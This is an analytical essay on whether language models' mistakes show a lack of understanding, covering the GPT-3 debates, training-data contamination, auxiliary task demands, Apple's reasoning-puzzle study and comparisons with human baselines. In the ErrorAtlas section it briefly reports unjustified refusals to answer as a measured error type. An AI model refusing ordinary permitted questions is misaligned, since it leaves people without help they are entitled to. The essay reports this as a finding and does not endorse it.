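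The dispute is over the figure of one in 10,000. It may be about right for an adult who is answering sincerely. But GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and a question about what eggs eat for breakfast could easily be the start of a whimsical story, in which "toast and fruit" is a good answer. Chance can also produce strange output. One of the printed failures, generated at the setting with some randomness, begins with someone stirring lemonade with a cigarette and ends with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting, the model wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. When there is randomness, the software can pick an unlikely phrase, and the model then has to continue from it, so the text can drift a long way.

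The grape juice story is harder to excuse. GPT-3 failed it at both settings, and the complete list contains the same story with other substances added to the drink. At the setting without randomness, the drinker ended up in hospital after bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after grape juice. Marcus and Davis had suggested that GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because phrases like it often follow phrases like "So you drink it". The four endings fit that explanation well. They suggest that GPT-3 was responding to the general shape of the story, in which an absentminded person with no sense of smell is plainly heading for trouble, and that what was in the glass had little effect on the ending. This is fairly strong evidence of pattern matching in stories about drinks, and it comes more from comparing the stories than from the strangeness of any one ending.

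The two sides tended to be struck by different outputs. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalled an email discussion in which Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

### Would larger models fix the errors?

In June 2022, Alexander's *My Bet* described what he saw as a recurring cycle. A company releases a model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model of the same kind does those tasks, and the critic finds new ones. Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that its predecessor, GPT-2, had failed in an earlier article by Marcus. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the failures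 from MIT Technology Review.

Alexander did not claim that this proved GPT-3 intelligent. He gave the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If you say "Hello" to it an hour into a conversation, it greets you as if you had just arrived. A programmer could easily fix that, and ELIZA would still understand nothing. His point was that errors that disappear in the next model cannot have been evidence of a permanent limit. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the errors were good evidence about the model that made them.

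Marcus replied within days in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He agreed that a system was now more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, had gone away. He cared whether the same kinds of failure kept appearing, whatever happened to the particular examples. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

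In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed. The bet would have settled very little. Our example of a system that understands had a 5% error rate, and two people who try 200 prompts on it in a day should find about ten failures. A better bet would have been on the error rate over a set of prompts that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

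Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, came closer to such a test by running 80 of the old prompts on the 2022 version, including some that the old version had got right. Under strict grading, successes rose only from 45% to 50%, and failures fell from 45% to 40%. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old version had failed, so he could not have seen any answers get worse. One answer that did get worse was to a question about how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but said five in 2022.

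Retesting only the failures can also make a model look better when it hasn't changed. If a model gets every prompt right half of the time, at random, it will get about half of its failed prompts right on a retest. At least two of Alexander's six prompts had already produced correct answers at the other setting in 2020, so some of his 4.5 points may be due to chance.

Davis and Marcus graded the answers themselves, and severely. They failed an answer that sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a soup spoon, because it went on to suggest a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. They also reported that the 2022 version was much less likely to give "risibly bizarre" answers or wander off the subject. The drop in bizarre answers matters more than the five percentage points, because the case against GPT-3 relied heavily on errors too strange for anything with understanding to make.

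By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than they sounded. Alexander suggested that modelling the world is a matter of degree, and that people build this ability up from simpler pattern matching and often fail at it. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did only a little better than GPT-3. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed to have proved anything and that the failures were "evidence (not proof)". He put the chance that AI would need a fundamentally new approach at 90%, and Alexander at 60%. Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a much larger model of the same design could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

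### What became of the examples

Hofstadter changed his view more publicly. In an interview posted in June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said that everything he used to believe was being overturned. He felt there was something in systems such as GPT-4 that "merits the word 'I'", although they still made too many mistakes for him to call them more intelligent than people. The change was less sudden than it looked. A comment on the same post quotes a book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which she writes that Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that AI progress terrified him.

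He said in the interview that a run of successes in chess, Go, translation and even poetry had shaken him. He did not say that the questions about eggs and bridges had misled him, and GPT-4 is a different system, so his change of mind does not retract what he wrote about GPT-3. He had once inferred a lack of concepts from a few bad answers. By 2023 he was inferring something like a mind from good answers, and that inference needs the same scrutiny as the first.

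The old prompts no longer cause many mistakes. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the prompts that Alexander had used. Those 15 are a small part of what Marcus and Davis had tried, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Davis and Marcus were right to warn that a newer model can fail where an older one succeeded. Still, today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, and it would be surprising if they got many of the 15 wrong.

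Critics have moved on to new examples. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests of newer systems up to April 2025, including one of OpenAI's o1-preview on maths and science problems. In 2026 many people shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, from February 2025, returns to the older argument, this time about reasoning models, which do better on such tasks partly because they can check their own work.

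### Prompts in the training data

A model may also get an old prompt right because the prompt was in its training data. Marcus raised this possibility in his first reply to Alexander, noting that companies keep their training data secret. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, the grape juice story had been on the web for years. One commenter on the GPT-4 post doubted that this would help much, since the articles mostly contained GPT-3's wrong continuations. But Marcus and Davis had also given sensible answers for some of the failures. For example, they had recommended tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs, so a later model could have learned that solution from their article.

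Observers can easily see cheating where there is none. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith, who had defended Schank's view of Watson, asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answers were contradictory, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible answer both times. He concluded that OpenAI was paying people to correct the answers by hand. To check, he varied the questions. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 gave an evasive answer, but a day later its answer was the match. He then asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire and got another evasive answer, which looked like proof that someone had fixed only the first question.

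Smith had suspected that OpenAI employed people to edit GPT-3's answers. Gelman reports in a postscript that OpenAI denied this and that Smith accepted he had been mistaken. A reader of Gelman's blog had meanwhile put the campfire question to GPT-3 several times and got a range of replies, one of which allowed for either a match or a bat. Smith was right to vary the question, but he had only one or two answers to each version, so he could not tell whether an answer had changed by chance or because someone had corrected it.

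A proper test would need more prompts and more repetitions. The tester would write, say, 50 new stories in which someone adds something to a drink, some harmless and some dangerous, keep them off the web, and run the old and new stories many times each on the current model. If the model gets 95% of the old ones right and 60% of the new ones, it has probably learned the published answers. If it does equally well on both, memorising those answers cannot explain the improvement. It would also help to run the new stories on the older model, if that is still possible, because they might be easier than the old ones. The tester would also have to report every result. If someone tried 200 new prompts and published only the one that failed, readers could not tell how rare the failure was.

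Nobody in this dispute did all that. Alexander tried one similar example alongside each old prompt and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. A commenter on the GPT-4 post rephrased a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. These checks are evidence against the crudest version of the suspicion, that the model knew only the exact wording. They are weaker evidence about whether it had learned to recognise this type of trick question. Another commenter there made what seems the fairest demand of the critics, that if some class of problem really stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a test from it that new models keep failing.

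### Analysing errors systematically

Researchers who build language systems routinely study errors, usually for a more practical purpose than deciding whether the system understands. In *Error Analysis, a.k.a. actually looking at our output*, Allaway (2026) describes the error analysis she did for one of her papers. She read through outputs, noticed types of error, labelled them and then measured how the system did on each type. This takes a lot of time, and a researcher can read only a limited number of outputs.

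Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated the process with a method called ErrorMap and used it to build a catalogue of model errors called ErrorAtlas. They took the results of 83 models on 35 existing sets of test questions and sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each set, roughly 7,000 in all. For each failure, another language model received the question, the wrong answer and, where available, the reference answer and some correct answers from other models. This model listed the steps a correct answer needs, checked the wrong answer against them and briefly labelled the first major error. ErrorMap then grouped the labels into categories, which it refined as more labels came in.

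The result was 17 categories of mistakes. Errors in logical reasoning were the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question asked for, then miscalculations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think researchers have neglected the omissions. Formatting mistakes, misuse of software tools and unjustified refusals to answer were further down the list.

This avoids the worst problem with the critics' lists, because nobody chose the failures for being striking. It also shows why a count of failures alone is a poor measure of understanding, since a model that solves a problem but formats the answer wrongly gets the same mark as one that misread the question.

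But the categories describe the errors in the text, not necessarily their causes. If an answer omits a required detail, the model that wrote it may have misunderstood the request, lost track of it or stopped too soon, and the labelling model is given only the text. A catalogue of failures also doesn't provide a likelihood ratio, because that requires knowing how often systems that understand make each kind of error, and the catalogue doesn't show which systems understand.

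Success on a task can have many causes, just as failure can, as the student who memorised the tutor's questions and the LOOK-UP program showed earlier. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues recognise this only for failure. They justify studying failures on the grounds that success "necessarily proves competence". Marcus and Davis graded it a success when GPT-3 ended a story about a person who drank bleach with that person going to hospital, but GPT-3 gave much the same ending to every version of the story. They also found that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when they reworded it as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". A system that guesses will get such a question right half of the time, so one right answer can at most double the odds that it knows.

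A right answer is stronger evidence of competence when a system without that competence would rarely give it. In the example at the start, such a system would be right half the time, and a right answer was much weaker evidence than a wrong one. If it would be right only once in 1,000 attempts, a single right answer would be nearly conclusive, provided the tester had chosen the question in advance. A question can come close to this if it requires a long, exact answer, but not if it is multiple-choice.

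ErrorAtlas draws only on answers marked wrong, so it leaves out right answers reached for bad reasons. The same method could be used to look for these, by giving the labelling model a sample of right answers and having it look for steps that don't support the conclusion.

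## Mistakes that come from the test

In the earlier example, one wrong answer cut the probability of understanding from 50% to 9% because we assumed a system that understands gets such questions wrong only 5% of the time. A bad test can raise that figure. Suppose the format of a question makes any system fail 40% of the time, whatever it knows. A system that understands will then fail 43% of the time and one that doesn't will fail 70%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to about 1.6. Starting from 50%, a wrong answer now lowers the probability of understanding only to 38%.

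Millière and Rathkopf think researchers often assume that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. They call this assumption "auxiliary oversight". An *auxiliary factor* is something in the test or the system that changes performance but is not part of the ability being tested. Psychologists know many examples. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere, and a student who cannot solve a problem in their head may solve it at once with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor for language models: task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

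### Asking a model about grammar

A tester might want to know whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is good English and "Every child have studied" is not. The tester can ask the model which sentence is better and have it reply with 1 or 2, or can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The question makes extra demands, because the model has to interpret it, compare the sentences and match the result to a number. These demands are auxiliary because they are not part of knowing how English verbs agree with their subjects. Young children also follow many grammar rules that they could not answer questions about.

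Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models: three small ones from the Flan-T5 family and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. They set four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items
- choosing the more plausible ending from a pair, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" (395 pairs)
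- judging the grammar of one sentence at a time
- choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair (735 pairs, which also supplied the sentences for the previous task).

For each task, one study compared reading a model's probabilities directly with using three differently worded prompts. The direct method nearly always did best. The prompted answers agreed less with the direct ones as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction.

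This matters because other researchers had drawn large conclusions from prompts alone. Hu and Levy cite Dentella and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to judge whether sentences were grammatical and concluded that it had a "critical lack of understanding" even of common words. This is an error-analysis argument, and its step from wrong answers to missing knowledge fails if a model can have learned a rule and still answer questions about it badly.

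Prompting can be fairer than reading off probabilities. When Hu and Levy tested GPT-3.5 on pairs of Mandarin sentences, it scored 80% with prompts and 60% when they compared the sentences' probabilities directly. They suggest that a model built mainly for English may benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra task demands hurt the performance of weaker models more, as they do with younger children. They tested 13 *base models*, which have had no further training to follow instructions, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared prompts with probabilities, and also used number patterns and trick questions to compare producing an answer with choosing one from a list. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs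 $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

The gap between the more and less demanding methods generally shrank as models got larger. This effect was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. The Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

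Guessing may explain part of the gap between choosing an answer and producing one. A model that knows nothing about the price of the coat will pick $1.50 over $3 about half the time, but it will hardly ever come up with $1.50 by itself. Choosing would then look like the more sensitive test even if the model had no ability to detect. The results for grammar and word prediction avoid this problem. Both grammar tests offered two options, so guessing helped equally in each, and the word-prediction test measured how much probability the model gave the right word.

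These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. If the gap shrinks as models get larger, it should matter least for the largest current models. The direct method has also become harder to use on commercial systems. OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities it requires for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Too little calculation, or two methods at once

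A model may also fail because it does too little calculation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from Huginn, an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can rework its internal numbers many times before it produces a word. Huginn had to complete a sentence about someone who tries to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars but needs larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few steps, the model gave more probability to "jars", but after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

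Only the amount of calculation had changed, so the early mistake doesn't show that Huginn lacked the knowledge to complete the sentence. With only two possible answers, Huginn could have completed that one sentence correctly by luck, but Geiping and colleagues found that extra steps also raised its scores on sets of reasoning questions. Reasoning models get a similar benefit from writing out intermediate steps. Muennighoff and colleagues, whom Millière and Rathkopf also cite, improved a model's results on hard maths and science questions by letting it write more before answering.

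The example of interference comes from modular addition, which works like a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a Transformer to do such sums and examined its internal workings as it learned. The model memorised the sums in its training data and also learned a general method that works for any sum. While it had both, the memorised answers interfered with its results on new sums. It became highly accurate on new sums only after further training removed the memorised answers.

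During that middle period, the model's outputs looked much like those of a model that had only memorised, so a tester who saw only the outputs would have had no good reason to suspect that the general method was there. The model could not yet reliably do new sums, so someone who uses "understanding" to mean an ability could fairly say that it did not yet understand modular addition, while someone who means an inner model could say that it already did, at least in part.

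### False-belief tests in 2026

In a false-belief test, a character misses an event, and the person or model being tested has to work out what the character still believes. For example, David leaves some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. When David comes back, he should still think the wine is in the garage.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 such passages to 41 models whose weights are public, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In half of the passages, the character saw the move. The researchers used the less demanding method, comparing the probabilities of the two locations as the next word. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, below the score of people who read the same passages.

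Completing a sentence might be an unfair test of a model trained to answer questions, so Trott and colleagues then turned the passages into questions for the 21 models that had this training. Average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve at all, so the format explains very little of the failure.

A similar excuse was much better supported in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The paper's harder test puts one belief inside another. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time. Guessing between the two colours in the text would give 50%, so the base model was systematically giving the true colour instead of Ben's belief. The instruction-trained version was right 94% of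 the time.

The extra training may not have taught the model to handle nested beliefs, because the base model could already combine the two beliefs when a prompt laid out the steps. Steele and colleagues gave it a prompt that divided the problem into Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, without stating a rule for choosing the answer. Its accuracy rose to about 99%. Solved examples alone had not helped, leaving it at 11%. The higher score doesn't show that the base model could have found the steps by itself, which is also part of understanding what Anna thinks.

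### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent dispute about mistakes that come from the test began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
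- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** restack some blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a solution with even one wrong move counted as a failure.

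Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and dropped to almost zero. On Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing it came at only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and in Checker Jumping at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. Near the collapse the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

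Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. Lawsen's main objections were that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, that long Tower of Hanoi solutions ran into output limits, and that the models could solve Tower of Hanoi if allowed to write a program.

Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. They removed these puzzles from a revised version of the study. But the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where there is a solution, so the impossible puzzles don't explain the collapse.

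The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write down a move, so a solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write. But Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, and a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they treated the solution as too long. In one output from another person's rerun, a model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". However, stopping early would not explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues report, the first of which typically came at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks.

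For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. A correct program works for any number of disks, so it is reasonable to say that it contains a general solution. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have reproduced it from its training text. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they did not allow programs. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

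A critic who dismissed the program just because a person would solve the puzzle by moving disks would be showing what Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it gets good results by a different method from ours. They argue that a model that adds by a general procedure unlike the human one can still add, whereas a model that only looks up memorised sums, as LOOK-UP did with distances, cannot. This seems the right standard, since a method matters if it limits which new cases the system can handle, whether or not it resembles human thought.

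Small slips explain more of the Tower of Hanoi result than output limits do. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It will solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts, with eight disks in 8%, and with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, in about 3 attempts out of 100,000. A graph of these scores would show a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same. In the actual result, the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and move 100 with ten, which is roughly what an error rate of 1% or 2% per move would produce.

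Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that picking tokens at random was causing the slips. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with the software always picking the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, though it had solved 18% of those puzzles with random picks. So random picking was not to blame for the collapse, but a model can still make slips without it.

A constant rate of slips does not explain all the failures. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, often by about move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. The contrast between the two puzzles is their best evidence for pattern matching, because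 an ability to plan moves under stated rules should not depend so much on how familiar the puzzle is.

The finding that giving the models an algorithm didn't help is weaker than it looks. The algorithm for Tower of Hanoi determines every move, but the one for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution. Someone can fully understand this procedure and still lose their place while carrying it out by hand.

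Later studies tried to separate such causes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) divided Tower of Hanoi into smaller problems for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model makes a mistake within a short stretch of moves, output length cannot be the reason. *LEAD* (2026) provided the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and made the model write out the position after every move. This distinguishes a model that picks the wrong move from one that loses track of where the pieces are.

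Apple tested models from around the start of 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. There seem to be no published scores for these newer models on the four puzzles, so it is unclear at what puzzle size their performance collapses, if it does. The original study is still good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures or solve some short, unfamiliar puzzles. It is much weaker evidence that they did not understand the rules of Tower of Hanoi, since they followed those rules for dozens of moves at a time.

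### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir would reject most of these excuses. Katzir asked ChatGPT to compare English sentences, and argued from its mistakes that language models are poor theories of how people know language. Hu and Levy quote Katzir's view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who loses track of a long sentence can usually recover with more time, which suggests that the person knew the grammar but ran short of memory or attention. As Hu and Levy interpret the argument, a language model is different because it always calculates its probabilities in the same way from the same learned numbers. It doesn't get tired or nervous, and Katzir held that more time and resources would not help it.

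Huginn and the reasoning models often do better with more time, so that part of the argument no longer holds. The rest is harder to dismiss. If a model gives the right probabilities to "has" and "have" but cannot say which sentence is better, it still lacks an ability after training. Hu and Levy propose counting the probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as performance. Katzir could fairly ask why the probabilities should have special status when most people only ever see the replies.

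What a mistake shows depends on which ability is in question. A model's failure to answer questions about grammar is direct evidence that it answers such questions poorly, but only indirect evidence about whether it has learned the rule for verbs. Someone who wants to use the model as a proofreader can take the failure at face value. Katzir is right that a repeatable failure always counts against something the system can do under those conditions, but this may not be the ability the tester set out to measure.

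### When the appeal becomes an excuse

Anyone can defend any system by supposing that something in the test caused its mistakes. In the example at the start, the format made every system fail 40% of the time. If defenders can raise that figure as far as they like, they can bring the likelihood ratio as close to 1 as they need, and no mistake will ever count against understanding.

Someone who defends a system by blaming the test must name the factor at fault, remove it, and see whether the error goes away. They have to name the factor before the new test, because otherwise they can always find another one afterwards. If the error stays, as it mostly did when Trott and colleagues changed the format of their passages, the defender has to give up that excuse. They may propose another, but each one that fails makes the next less believable. Rewording a question can't remove interference between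 circuits, so a defender who blames it needs evidence from inside the model.

If a change to the test removes the error, the tester should check that it did not supply the missing ability. One way is to give the same help with a different task. Steele and colleagues did this with a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B. In one task, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. The model usually gave Carol's belief correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on who painted last, which suggests that it was partly repeating the latest colour. After four solved examples, it was right 87% of the time, whoever painted last. In another task, the text stated both what someone believed and what was true. Similar examples raised a larger model's accuracy to 95%, but the small model only picked up a strategy that depended on sentence order, and its answers about beliefs got worse.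 So the examples brought out an ability the small model already had in the first task, but could not create one in the second.

The rule also applies to successes, with a suspected shortcut in place of the auxiliary factor. In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on nested beliefs when the text mentioned only one colour, so it could answer correctly by repeating that colour. Its score was 28% when the text mentioned two colours.

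## Human and machine errors compared

The earlier calculations used invented figures for how often a system that understands would make mistakes. People are the obvious source of real figures, because native speakers understand everyday English. A *human baseline* is the score people get on the same test, ideally under the same conditions.

A mistake is weaker evidence against understanding when people make more mistakes themselves. A system that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong half of the time. If people are wrong 5% of the time, a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 10 against understanding. If people are wrong 15% of the time, the ratio is about 3.3, and at 27% it is less than 2. The 15% and 27% are real results from two ways of asking people the same 40 questions, so it matters a good deal which way is fairer.

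### Who deceived whom

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) put 40 questions about the meaning of short texts to seven models and 400 people. One question gives the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy (the answer is yes). The sentences used common verbs and people's names, with no pronouns or negation. The team asked about meaning because critics of its earlier work had objected that models may know grammar without being able to answer questions about it. The work first appeared in 2023, but the tests in the final version, published in November 2024, date from December 2023 and February 2024.

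The correct answer was yes for half of the questions and no for the other half. In "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", Molly was not kissed, although "Molly" and "kissed" are in the same clause. Judging by the published samples, a program that answered yes whenever the name and the verb occurred together would get the yes questions right and the no questions wrong. It would score 50%, so the test is good at exposing that shortcut.

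Each model answered every question six times, three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. Each person answered 20 of the questions three times. People were right about 90% of the time and hardly ever changed their answers. The seven models together did no better than chance and were less consistent. Google's Bard gave the same answer all three times on 66% of the questions, and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, did so on 83%. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so even Bard was not answering at random. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language" and make "distinctly non-human errors".

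The group average is a poor basis for that conclusion because the models differed so much. Bard scored below chance, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and GPT-4 scored 83%, or about seven mistakes in 40 questions. If the questions are independent, GPT-4's result is thousands of times as likely for a system with a 15% error rate as for one that guesses. GPT-4 might have used a more sophisticated shortcut, but it was not guessing or merely relying on which words occur together.

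Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that they should judge models by the best one. They replied that the best model should then be compared with the best people, and that 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes. But the other 349 people understand English too, so doing worse than the top 51 doesn't show that a model fails to understand it.

### Reading once or rereading

A team at Princeton and other American universities suspected that the people had done so well because they could look back at the text. To test this, the team gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and the question together and got 85.2% right. The other half read the text first, could not return to it once the question appeared, and got 73.0% right. The team posted the results as Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*,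 and published a revised version as Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*.

On one-word answers, Falcon scored 76% and GPT-4 81%, according to the 2025 version. Both did better than the people who couldn't reread and worse than the people who could. The differences are small. On a test of 40 questions, Falcon led the people who couldn't reread by about one question, and GPT-4 trailed those who could by less than two.

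The new participants who could reread still did worse than the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks, which they say the original study counted in people's scores. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. Counting them wouldn't explain the whole difference anyway, because they made up 5% of the questions, and perfect scores on them would raise 85% only to 86%. Practice may be a better explanation, since the original participants answered every question three times.

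Rakshit and colleagues think the version without rereading is the better test of comprehension. People normally hear or read a sentence once, and mostly go back only when they haven't understood it. Someone who scans the text for the answer is doing something closer to solving a puzzle. Rakshit and colleagues also point out that some models' predictions correlate with how long people spend on each word when they cannot look back.

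However, a model never has to remember a text that has disappeared, because it can use every word in its input. Taking the text away from people adds a demand on memory, an auxiliary factor that affects only the human scores. If someone forgets whether Mary kissed Alice or Alice kissed Mary, the mistake is weak evidence about their English. Forgetting can't explain the same mistake in a model that still has both sentences available. People also normally reread a contract or a recipe to understand it. The 85% is therefore the fairer baseline for judging whether a model understands these sentences, while the 73% would suit a claim that it follows them as well as someone listening to a conversation.

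With the fairer baseline, people still beat all the models Dentella and colleagues tested, though they beat GPT-4 only narrowly. Newer models have closed the gap. In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, on the same questions, and neither made any errors. The questions had been public for at least a year by then, so GPT-5 could have seen them in training. Rakshit and colleagues wrote fresh versions of some other sentences to avoid this problem, but not of these questions. Dentella and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply.

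### Kissing and being kissed

In 40% of the questions, the verb described an action that people often return, such as "kiss", "hug" or "greet". In one text, Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her. A reader who imagines the scene might reasonably say yes.

All three groups of people, the original participants and two new groups, did worse on these questions. So did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. Llama 2 gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on all 40 questions, even though only 66% of its written answers had been right, but its preference was also weaker with verbs like "kiss". Rakshit and colleagues take the shared pattern as a sign that people and models are drawing the same everyday inference.

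That may be true of some answers, but it is hard to believe of one they print. The model Mixtral answered that Mary was kissed, and one reason it gave was that she kissed Alice, "solidifying the notion that Mary engaged in kissing activity". It never suggested that anyone kissed Mary back. It seems to have confused kissing with being kissed, the mistake the test was designed to detect. A person and a model can therefore give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

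The marking was also a problem. When asked whether Andrew was laughed at, Falcon correctly replied that he was, by Molly, but the original study marked this wrong. In another case, a model was marked wrong for replying that there was not enough information to tell whether Molly hugged John. The text didn't say whether she did, but the expected answer was no. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge all 840 of the models' longer answers again, with at least five people per question, and overturned a mark if at least 80% of them disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the models' score by 16 percentage points. On a further 38% of the answers, the judges did not reach 80% agreement either way. Researchers should be able to get people to agree on which answers are wrong before claiming that models fail a simple test of comprehension.

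Two members of the original team, Günther and Leivada, have since worked on a test where the expected answers go beyond the text. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one example, Mary said Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and he hasn't mowed it. Logically, he could still have got the money for some other reason, but people usually infer that he didn't. In cases like this, they gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time. In another example, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John isn't hungry. The expected answer is that there is pizza anyway, and people gave such answers 57% of the time.

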